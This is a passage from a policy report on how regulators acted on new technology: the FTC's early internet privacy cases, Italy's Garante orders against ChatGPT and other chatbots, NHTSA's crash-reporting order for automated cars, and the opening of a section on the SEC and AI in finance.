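The survey measured what sites published, not what they did with the data, so a site with no notice might still have treated its customers' details with great care. Staff did not check whether sites used cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. But the survey gave the agency a number that anyone could check and that the agency could measure again, which Varney had lacked in 1995.

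All five commissioners voted to send the report to Congress. They asked for a law on children's privacy and put off any recommendation on adults' privacy. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write voluntary guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you" (Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*).

### GeoCities and the broken promise

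The FTC announced its first internet privacy case, against GeoCities, on 13 August 1998. GeoCities gave its members free home pages and was one of the most visited sites on the web. It had more than 1.8 million members, about 200,000 of them aged between 3 and 15, according to the complaint, *In the Matter of GEOCITIES, a corporation*.

GeoCities asked new members to fill in a form, with optional questions about education, income, marital status, occupation and interests. It said it would not release the optional answers without permission and would use the rest only to send members offers they had requested. The FTC alleged that outside marketers received both sets of answers. It also alleged that GeoCities falsely claimed to run a children's club and contests itself, when volunteers outside the company were collecting and keeping the children's details.

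Deception suited the case because the FTC had only to compare what the company said with what it did. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the agency must show that a statement or practice is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices, but not that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. Unfairness, the other half of Section 5, is harder to prove. Since 1994 the statute has required a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC could easily show that GeoCities had told a woman advertisers would not learn her income, but it is difficult to say what injury she suffers when they do.

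GeoCities settled without admitting that it had broken the law, but the order required much more of the company than telling the truth. According to the FTC's *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998), GeoCities had to post a prominent notice of what it collected and who received it, let people see and remove their information, and get a parent's express consent before collecting details from a child of twelve or under. It also had to ask the marketers to delete what they had received, and stop dealing with any that refused. Lawyers call such terms "fencing-in" because they are meant to keep a company that has broken the law from coming close to doing so again.

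No statute required an ordinary website to do any of this. The agency could impose such duties on GeoCities because the company had broken a promise, but it could not impose them on the whole industry. Commissioner Orson Swindle said his vote for the settlement did not necessarily mean he would support the same requirements for other sites (Chief Marketer's *GeoCities to Clarify Privacy Policy After FTC Proceeding*).

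The FTC's order against GeoCities imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost the company $11,000. The order had the usual twenty-year term and outlasted the site, which Yahoo bought in 1999 and closed in 2009.

### Companies that promise nothing

One medical clinic in the 1998 survey invited patients to send in their names, insurers and medical problems through its website, and asked whether they wanted information on topics such as diabetes and urinary incontinence. The site did not say what the clinic would do with the answers, so selling them would not have broken a promise. Landesberg and colleagues conceded that the FTC generally could not require companies to adopt a privacy policy. Some practices might be unfair or deceptive in themselves, and in a 1997 letter to the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, FTC staff had given their opinion that selling children's personal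 details without a parent's consent was probably one of them.

The law therefore gave a cautious company a reason to stay silent or to promise very little. But members of Congress, the FTC and the industry's own associations were all pressing companies to post privacy notices voluntarily, and the FTC could hold each company to what its notice said. Self-regulation therefore extended the agency's authority with each new notice, whether or not anyone planned it. By January 2000 a law firm was warning clients that they could be liable even though Congress had passed no general law on internet privacy (Wiggin and Dana's *Beware* (2000)).

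Congress closed the gap for children within months by passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998. The act requires sites to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, regardless of what the site has promised. Congress did not adopt the Commission's milder proposal for older children, which would have let parents have the children's information removed. The FTC wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in April 2000. About a year later, 91% of children's sites posted a privacy policy, up from 24% in 1998, according to FTC figures in InternetNews' *FTC Settles With Three Sites on Kid Privacy*.

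### The divided recommendation of 2000

The Commission continued to hold off on acting to protect adults' privacy. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, found that about 66% of the busier websites posted some statement about personal information, but only 10% touched on all four principles (FTC). A majority of commissioners decided to give the industry more time, in the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999). In February and March 2000 the staff repeated their own survey, this time reading the policies to see what they offered. The table compares the results, which the agency published in *Privacy Online* (2000), with those from 1998.

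| | Random sample, 1998 | Most popular sites, 1998 | Random sample, 2000 | Most popular sites, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites surveyed | 674 | 111 | 335 | 91 |
| Collected personal information | 92% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Disclosed anything about it | 14% | 71% | 88% | 100% |
| Offered both notice and choice | – | – | 41% | 60% |
| Covered all four principles, at least in part | – | – | 20% | 42% |
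| Displayed a privacy seal | – | – | 8% | 45% |

The rise from 14% to 88% overstates the progress because the two random samples came from different populations. The 1998 sample included many very small businesses, while the 2000 sample included only sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. The rise from 71% to 100% among the most popular sites is a fairer measure.

Pitofsky told the Senate Commerce Committee that the 88% included sites that, in effect, gave notice that they did not protect privacy. Seal programmes, in which a private body certifies a site's practices, could punish an offender only by taking the seal away. On 22 May 2000 the Commission voted three to two to ask Congress for a general law requiring commercial websites to follow all four principles. Under the proposal, an agency would set the details through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, which was quicker than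 the procedure Congress had left the FTC in 1980.

Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed". He argued that the 20% figure was low mainly because sites had not mentioned access or security, and Varney, by then speaking for the industry, added that a site might be secure without advertising how. The staff had anticipated this point and reported that 41% of the random sample met the standard when access and security were left out.

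Thomas Leary, the other dissenter, made a better argument in his statement to the Senate, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). The survey counted policies and could not show whether consumers wanted more than they were getting. The proposed law would also bind an online bookseller but not a local bookshop that kept the same records of its customers' reading. Leary wanted a law that required clear notices from both and then let customers choose between companies. Pitofsky conceded at the hearing that treating online and offline business so differently "just does not hold up".

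Another commissioner, Sheila Anthony, used the policies of popular sites to show the weakness of notice alone. One policy began by saying that the customer's privacy was important, but stated three pages later that the company could disclose personal information "for any reason" it thought reasonable. Jason Catlett, who ran a website that helped people avoid junk mail and telemarketing, told the senators that a site's customers could do nothing if it said it sold telephone numbers, or if it didn't mention the subject.

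Several Democrats on the committee supported legislation, as did the Republican Conrad Burns, but the White House preferred a narrower bill on financial privacy (FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*). Congress passed no general privacy law. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's choice as FTC chair, said it was too soon to recommend one and promised to put more staff on enforcement. The recommendation had lasted less than eighteen months, but the orders, the children's rule and the practice of bringing cases all continued after the change of party.

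### Did the voluntary principles delay a law?

Five years passed between the first workshop and the request for a general law. Spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, and much of the business relied on customer data. In 1998 companies and trade associations formed the Online Privacy Alliance to promote voluntary standards, and by 2000 it had over a hundred members. This looks like the entrenchment Wansley describes, in which an industry organises while a regulator gathers evidence.

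Varney left the FTC in 1997 for the law firm Hogan & Hartson and became an adviser to the alliance. This strengthens the criticism, because a commissioner who expects to work for an industry may be less willing to regulate it. At the hearing in May 2000 she opposed giving her old agency "broad regulatory authority" over the internet. However, she had publicly argued for self-regulation in 1996, so there is little sign that the job changed her mind. She also told the senators that Congress might eventually have to act on unreadable notices, and that a company which promised privacy and then reserved the right to do as it liked "ought to be prosecuted".

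The Commission might have asked for a general privacy law in 1998, when it asked for the children's law. A general law would probably have failed then too, though it had a better chance than in 2000, when the industry was much richer. Congress passed the children's law four months after a unanimous Commission asked for it, but children were an unusually easy case. In one survey, 97% of parents whose children used the internet thought websites should not sell children's information, and industry groups had already accepted some role for parents. Before 1998 a general law had little chance, because the agency had no figures and some commissioners had doubted that privacy was its concern.

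Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog take the opposing view in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), arguing that the FTC built a working body of law without Congress. They say that privacy lawyers study the settlements much as they would court decisions, and that the agency gradually moved beyond policing simple broken promises. In 2004 it acted against a company that had changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. In 2009 it acted against the retailer Sears, which had disclosed how much its software tracked people only deep in a long licence agreement. Such cases partly addressed Anthony's complaint.

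Settlements are still a weak substitute for a statute. They bind one company at a time, courts seldom test the legal theories behind them, and a company can avoid many of them by promising little about privacy. The FTC effectively made law for businesses that deal with the public and want its trust. It did much less about data brokers, which buy and sell personal records without dealing with the people they describe.

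The orders remain the core of federal privacy enforcement. The largest penalty came in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers when it first brings a case against a company, so the threat of an order now matters more. Successive chairs have kept using the method, including on companies' claims about AI. In January 2025, in the last days of Lina Khan's chairmanship, the Commission proposed an order against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, for misleading customers about its security, and made it final that May under her successor. By the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a general privacy law, but about twenty states had, and those laws apply to companies whether or not they have made any promises.

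## Italy's privacy regulator and ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, forbids organisations to use personal data without a legal reason. European regulators can therefore act on privacy even when a company has broken no promise, whereas the FTC usually needed a broken promise. On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Il Foglio (2023) wrote that the order had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law.

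OpenAI changed the service within a month, and the authority let it resume. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

### An order with one signature

Italy's privacy regulator is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, known as the Garante or Garante Privacy. Parliament elects its four board members for seven-year terms. In 2023 the president was Pasquale Stanzione, a law professor, and the other members were Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and the lawyer Guido Scorza.

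The board normally decides together, but the Garante's internal rules let the president act alone when a matter is too urgent to convene the others in time. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days. Stanzione signed the ChatGPT order alone, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

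Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, which gave the Italian regulator the power to restrict ChatGPT. The GDPR also has its own urgent procedure, in Article 66, which allows provisional measures for up to three months in cases that another country's authority would normally lead. Stanzione did not need it, because OpenAI did not yet have a lead authority and each national authority could act in its own territory.

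Carlo Blengino, a lawyer, objected on a mailing list that the order did not explain why the matter could not wait for the full board (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). The objection is fair, since ChatGPT had been available since November and the board met nine days after the order.

### The grounds for the order

Garante Privacy (2023) listed four failings in the order. OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to the people whose data it had collected. It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. Stanzione applied the limit to everyone in Italy, partly because OpenAI could not tell which users were children.

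A data breach started the inquiry but was not one of the order's grounds, although the Garante's public statement mentioned it (AGI, 2023). On 20 March, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The four listed failings had existed since the launch. The breach gave the authority an opportunity to act on them, much as Kingdon's theory would suggest.

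The Garante needed little evidence for its order. A missing privacy notice or age check is visible from outside, and Garante staff had confirmed the lack of information themselves. The GDPR made these omissions violations without proof of harm, whereas the EPA's analysts had needed years of blood samples to tie gasoline to children's lead levels.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April. On 11 April the board set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the limit once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

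One condition was that OpenAI change its legal basis for training on users' data. It had relied on its contract with users, and the board told it to use either their consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh them. People can object to such use. OpenAI chose legitimate interest and provided a form for opting out of training.

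OpenAI reported its changes on 28 April, and the service returned that day. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company had published a notice about training and given users across Europe a form to object or request deletion. New users had to enter a date of birth. The site turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed.

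The accuracy requirement was harder to meet. The board had asked for a way to correct false statements about a person or, where that was technically impossible, to delete the person's data. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to correct such statements and that people could send requests by email or through the form.

The last two conditions caused friction. OpenAI eventually proposed verifying ages through an outside company, Yoti, which could check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. For the required public information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two papers. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it first, and refused to let the company use the Garante's logo.

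Keeping Italians off ChatGPT did not affect the Italian data already used to train it. The regulator's limit gave it leverage because OpenAI wanted to restore the service.

### The task force and the fine

In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a ChatGPT task force. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own inquiries. The task force's May 2024 report offered only "preliminary views" (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

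The Garante notified OpenAI of formal proceedings in January 2024. The board adopted its decision on 2 November, with Cerrina Feroni presenting the case, and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to:

- report the breach to the Garante
- show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training
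- inform people properly
- check ages
- run the campaign ordered in 2023

None of these violations concerned accuracy, the 2023 ground most closely related to how the model behaves. OpenAI defended its privacy record and said the ruling undermined Italy's AI ambitions (Gülen, 2024, *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*).

### The Rome judgment

After OpenAI challenged the fine, the court suspended it in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

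Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in one EU country answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2019 opinion that when a company creates such a base during a case, the case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists.

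The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations. It had sent Ireland the files on those and kept the files on violations that had ended. Colla replied that continuing violations were the opinion's "main" subject, not its only one, and that a test based on the type of violation would force a court to examine the merits before it knew which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

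The opinion's text supports Colla because it refers to any pending proceeding, but the practical result is troubling. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique for the European Law Blog, Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If they are right, nobody can punish what happened at the launch. The law firm Advant Nctm, however, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026)).

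The court published its reasons on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and says the removal is temporary.

OpenAI could not have made this argument if the Garante had finished its case before 15 February 2024. The Garante issued an emergency order ten days after the breach, then took ten months to open formal proceedings and another nine to reach a decision.

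### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

In February 2023, before it acted on ChatGPT, the Garante imposed an urgent limit on Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It has since taken on several more AI cases.

| Service | Urgent limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | February 2023 | €5 million fine in April 2025, which the company challenged in court |
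| ChatGPT | March 2023, suspended in April | €15 million fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Limit still in force in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | None | €158,000 fine in July 2026, with 120 days to report on changes |

The Garante can clearly repeat the urgent step, but doing so changes a product only when the company wants to stay in Italy. The two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, told the Garante that European law did not apply to them. The Garante's limit has largely kept the service out of Italy without improving it. Christakis and Monga point out that a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, and that under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending case by opening an EU office.

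The Garante conducted an ordinary investigation of Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. It found weak age checks and a late assessment of the privacy risks. It ordered the company to make minors' accounts private by default and to prevent children it had blocked from immediately registering again, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

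### The board since 2023

The board that restricted ChatGPT has been incomplete since Scorza resigned in January 2026. In July, Stanzione said that parliament urgently needed to fill the seat, in a speech to its members (Radiocor's *Privacy*). He described data protection as a precondition of freedom and democracy, a much broader justification than Christine Varney's argument at the FTC that online commerce needed consumers' trust. In June 2026 the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, was investigating taxi costs and reimbursements claimed by the authority's leadership (Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026)).

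The members' term ends in 2027, according to Advant Nctm's *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026). Their successors will inherit the DeepSeek limit and could lift it. Italy has not yet had the kind of leadership change that tested the American cases in this report.

### Acting alone

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the 2023 order disproportionate. Critics could point out that it cut off every user in Italy from a service available across Europe, while other authorities were still asking questions. A letter with a deadline might have produced the same notice and forms.

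Ireland later got results with less disruption than Italy. In June 2024 its authority persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop. But both companies already had their European base in Ireland and an established regulator, while OpenAI had neither in March 2023. The joint European effort took thirteen months to produce preliminary views.

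The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits the Garante and the other investigations with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and with pushing OpenAI to establish itself in Europe. The first claim is convincing because the changes closely match the board's conditions. The second is weaker because OpenAI had set up its Irish company six days before the order. The order seems justified as a way to get a response, though Stanzione should have explained the urgency. The fine is harder to defend because the Garante went ahead after Ireland had taken the lead, knowing that its jurisdiction was open to dispute, while other authorities handed over their files.

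### What privacy law cannot reach

When the Garante issued the order, the paid version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. None of the nine conditions concerned what GPT-4 could do. Even if the Garante's staff had worried that it might help someone write malicious software or deceive people on a large scale, the GDPR gave them no direct power to regulate those abilities.

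The line is less clear when a harmful ability depends on a person's data. A photograph of someone is personal data, so in 2025 the Garante could restrict Clothoff, a British Virgin Islands company's app for generating fake nude images of real people (Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026)). The Garante also warned users of such tools, including Grok and ChatGPT, that making realistic fakes of others without consent could break the law.

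An official who used data protection law to stop a model because of dangers other than privacy would still need grounds in the GDPR. The company could then get the order lifted by fixing its notices and forms without changing the model, as OpenAI did in four weeks. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the European Commission, not the national privacy authorities, power over the most capable general-purpose models. When Italy passed its own AI law in 2025, parliament gave the main supervisory roles to the national digital and cybersecurity agencies and left the Garante responsible for personal data.

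## US car-safety regulators and automated driving

American car-safety law covers how an automated car drives, whereas European privacy law gave Italy's regulator no power over what GPT-4 could do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall of any vehicle whose performance poses an unreasonable risk. But it does not license new cars, so it usually has to find dangers after the cars are on the road. In June 2021, under an old power to demand information, it ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The order stayed in force after the officials who issued it had left, and after a change of president that many people had expected to end it.

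### Cars that need no approval

*Regulatory Capacity* (2026) describes the FDA as a gatekeeper that has approved medicines before sale since 1962. NHTSA, by contrast, writes safety standards, and carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla had certified itself. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the technical basis for that certification the same day, when the cars were already in use.

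Traditionally, states licensed drivers and NHTSA regulated vehicles, and software that drives did not fit neatly into either category. NHTSA resolved this by classifying the software as "motor vehicle equipment", which brought it under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The agency could then treat bad driving by the software as a defect, like a faulty brake, and require a recall even though no federal standard covers how the software drives.

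Two court decisions against General Motors helped regulators. In 1975 a federal appeals court accepted that failures caused by foreseeable misuse could count as a defect, so a system that tempts drivers to stop watching the road might also be defective. In 1977 the same court said the purpose of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act was to prevent injuries before they happened.

But the agency could investigate only the crashes it knew about. Until 2021 it learned of them haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to get in touch, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

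### The order of June 2021

Steven Cliff, NHTSA's acting administrator, had come from California's air-pollution agency. Ann Carlson, its chief counsel, was an environmental law professor. On 29 June 2021 Carlson signed the order, which relied on a clause letting the agency "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". Cliff announced the order and said in NHTSA's press release that the data would also help "instill public confidence" in federal oversight.

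The order was an enforcement measure, so NHTSA did not have to propose it for public comment first. It did need the White House budget office's approval to question so many companies. NHTSA asked for emergency approval the day Carlson signed the order and got it the next day, but only for six months, according to its application for an extension (NHTSA, 2021).

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers Level 2 driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed but the human must watch the road at all times. It also covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. The order applies only to the companies it names, which in 2021 included Tesla, Waymo, Apple and Verizon, so car owners do not have to report.

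A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact. The rule also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The duty begins when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. In 2021 the penalty for failing to report was up to $22,992 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $115 million.

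In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the agency's crash-reporting order left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

### The dispute over Missy Cummings

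In October 2021, four months after the order, NHTSA chose Missy Cummings as its senior adviser for safety. Cummings was an engineering professor at Duke University and a former Navy fighter pilot. She had told a Senate committee in 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use, and she had often criticised Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for letting drivers stop paying attention. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that her record was "extremely biased against Tesla", and thousands of people signed an online petition against her. Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, replied that Musk was welcome to call him.

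The critics' stronger argument was that Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, which sold driver-assistance equipment, a financial interest she had to give up. Their objection to her published opinions of Autopilot was weaker, because an agency with few software specialists could hardly recruit one with no opinion of the best-known product in the field. She took the post, reportedly agreed to stay out of Tesla matters, and had moved to George Mason University by early 2023.

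Cummings did not create the order, and it did not depend on her judgement. Tesla itself supplied the crash reports about its cars, so Musk could not discredit them by calling an adviser biased.

### Counts without miles

NHTSA has received thousands of crash reports since 2021, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems over about ten months, of which Tesla had reported 273 and Honda 90. It also listed 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them Waymo's.

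Those figures don't show that Tesla's system was more dangerous than Honda's. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, says that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If one company had 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another had 10 in 1 million miles, the first would report four times as many crashes, even though the second crashed five times as often per mile.

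Mileage alone would not make the Level 2 figures comparable. Teslas send crash data to the company almost at once, while some other makers hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. Companies that monitor their cars more closely therefore have more crashes to report. Some drivers also use these systems mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a fair comparison would need the miles driven on each type of road.

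Robotaxi figures are better, because the operator owns the cars and records nearly everything. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crash reports with estimates for human drivers. But Waymo does this voluntarily, and a company with a poor safety record has little reason to do the same.

### From crash reports to a recall

NHTSA uses individual reports as leads. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving software after four reports filed under its crash-reporting order described crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

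The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes how Avride, a small robotaxi developer, went from investigation to recall within four months. NHTSA opened the investigation on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects sticking out into the lane. On 20 August the agency received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles, whose software could change lanes or merge without yielding. Avride was to update them all by the end of the month.

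NHTSA could have heard of these crashes in other ways, but by far the most likely source is the order, which applied to Avride. Only one of the 16 crashes injured anyone, and only slightly, and newspapers seldom cover crashes this minor. The investigation was justified because one small fleet had 16 crashes involving similar mistakes; no single crash of this kind would have been enough. Avride responded that its crashes per mile had steadily fallen, but the crash reports are not enough to confirm or refute this.

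### The industry's objections

Carmakers complained about burden, confidentiality and misleading comparisons. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), commented in the first round and was still questioning the order's definitions in 2026. Its members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States.

NHTSA agreed with the companies that the data should not be used to compare makers, and it printed warnings beside the data, but newspapers ranked the makers anyway. The agency has not asked for mileage, although it could, since the statute also allows it to demand "answers to specific questions". In May 2026 it described the order as an early-warning system built on individual reports, not one designed for adjusted comparisons.

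NHTSA conceded that companies could ask to keep three items secret: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Its 2021 order stated that it gave no assurance of privacy for anything else. The agency chose that wording because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that business information could be exempt from release when a company had kept it private and handed it over under an assurance of privacy.

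Tesla has regularly withheld its crash accounts from the public, though NHTSA's investigators still see the full text. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, argued in comments to the agency that what happens on a public road should rarely count as a trade secret. The trade-secret exception weakens public scrutiny because the account is often the only part of a report that explains who did what.

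The complaint that the order was burdensome had the most effect. Late in 2024, Reuters reported that one of Donald Trump's transition teams wanted to abolish the order, which Tesla disliked. Musk had by then spent heavily on Trump's campaign. Cliff had left in 2022 to run California's air agency, and Carlson, who succeeded him as acting head, had also left. In April 2025 the new administration kept the order but eased it. Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), had been general counsel of Motional, a robotaxi developer, when Motional received the first order.

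| | 2021 order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with updates only when there is something new |
| What makes a crash serious | A death, hospital treatment, an air bag, a tow-away, or any involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, but the pedestrian or cyclist must have been struck, and a tow-away counts only for automated driving systems |
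| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
| Several companies with a link to one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless others know something different |
| Months with no crash | A report saying so | No report |

The law firm Sidley's briefing, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded that the order's basic structure had not changed. Some of the dropped requirements were clearly wasteful, such as filing monthly reports when nothing had happened. The $1,000 threshold mostly excludes crashes in which someone drove into a stationary robotaxi, though a car that stops abruptly in traffic can be partly to blame for being hit.

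NHTSA now estimates that complying with the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees across the industry. The remaining complaint about burden is therefore hard to take seriously. Most of the fourteen comments the agency received after its March 2026 request supported a three-year extension. One commenter wanted Level 2 systems removed from the order, but NHTSA refused because reports on those systems had led to numerous investigations, and it left the order unchanged.

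Enforcement also continued under the new leadership. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after Tesla took months to report some crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

### What companies do not know

The duty to report starts only when a company learns of a crash, which favours companies that don't look for crashes. Consumer Reports cited a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but not to detect crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

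Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company that can receive such data to check it for crashes. NHTSA replied, correctly, that its definition already covers information from any source, but this did not address the proposal, since Ford had no information until someone else supplied it. The FTC's early privacy cases left a similar gap for websites that made no privacy promises.

### Evidence for a later rule

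A reporting order partly addresses the problem Wansley describes, in which an industry entrenches itself while the agency waits for facts. NHTSA had to show only that it needed to know whether automated cars were dangerous, and it asked for the information when robotaxis were still a small business. The companies now supply the facts, and a court reviewing a future rule could see them.

The crash reports, however, had less influence on the rule now in preparation than one might expect. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the agency would seek comments on the "behavioral competencies" that automated vehicles should have and on tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the effort to Waymo cars that drove through construction zones at speed and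 failed to stop for school buses. Morrison also complained that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A company's cars could do all of this without crashing, and the company would then not have to report it to NHTSA under the order. In May 2026 the agency had declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

The same leadership is removing requirements that assume a human driver, and has proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless cars. This may help explain why it kept the order. An agency that lets more driverless cars onto the road needs some way to assure the public that it will notice when they crash, as Cliff argued in 2021.

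The order is still easy to end. The current version runs for three years from April 2025, the budget office must periodically renew its approval of the paperwork, and a chief counsel could withdraw the order with a signature. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which would make it much harder to repeal. The rulemaking would also reopen the questions the agency set aside in May 2026, including those about near misses and Level 2.

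## Gary Gensler and artificial intelligence in finance

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from April 2021 to January 2025, thought banks and investment firms might come to rely on the same few AI models, make the same mistake together and cause a financial crisis. NHTSA could order companies to report crashes because its statute covers unsafe vehicles. The SEC's powers were less suited to the risk Gensler saw, since they mostly cover how firms treat investors and how markets run. The rule it proposed in July 2023 on AI and similar technology dealt with brokers and advisers who put their own profits ahead of their customers' interests. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 under a new chairman.

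### The 2020 paper

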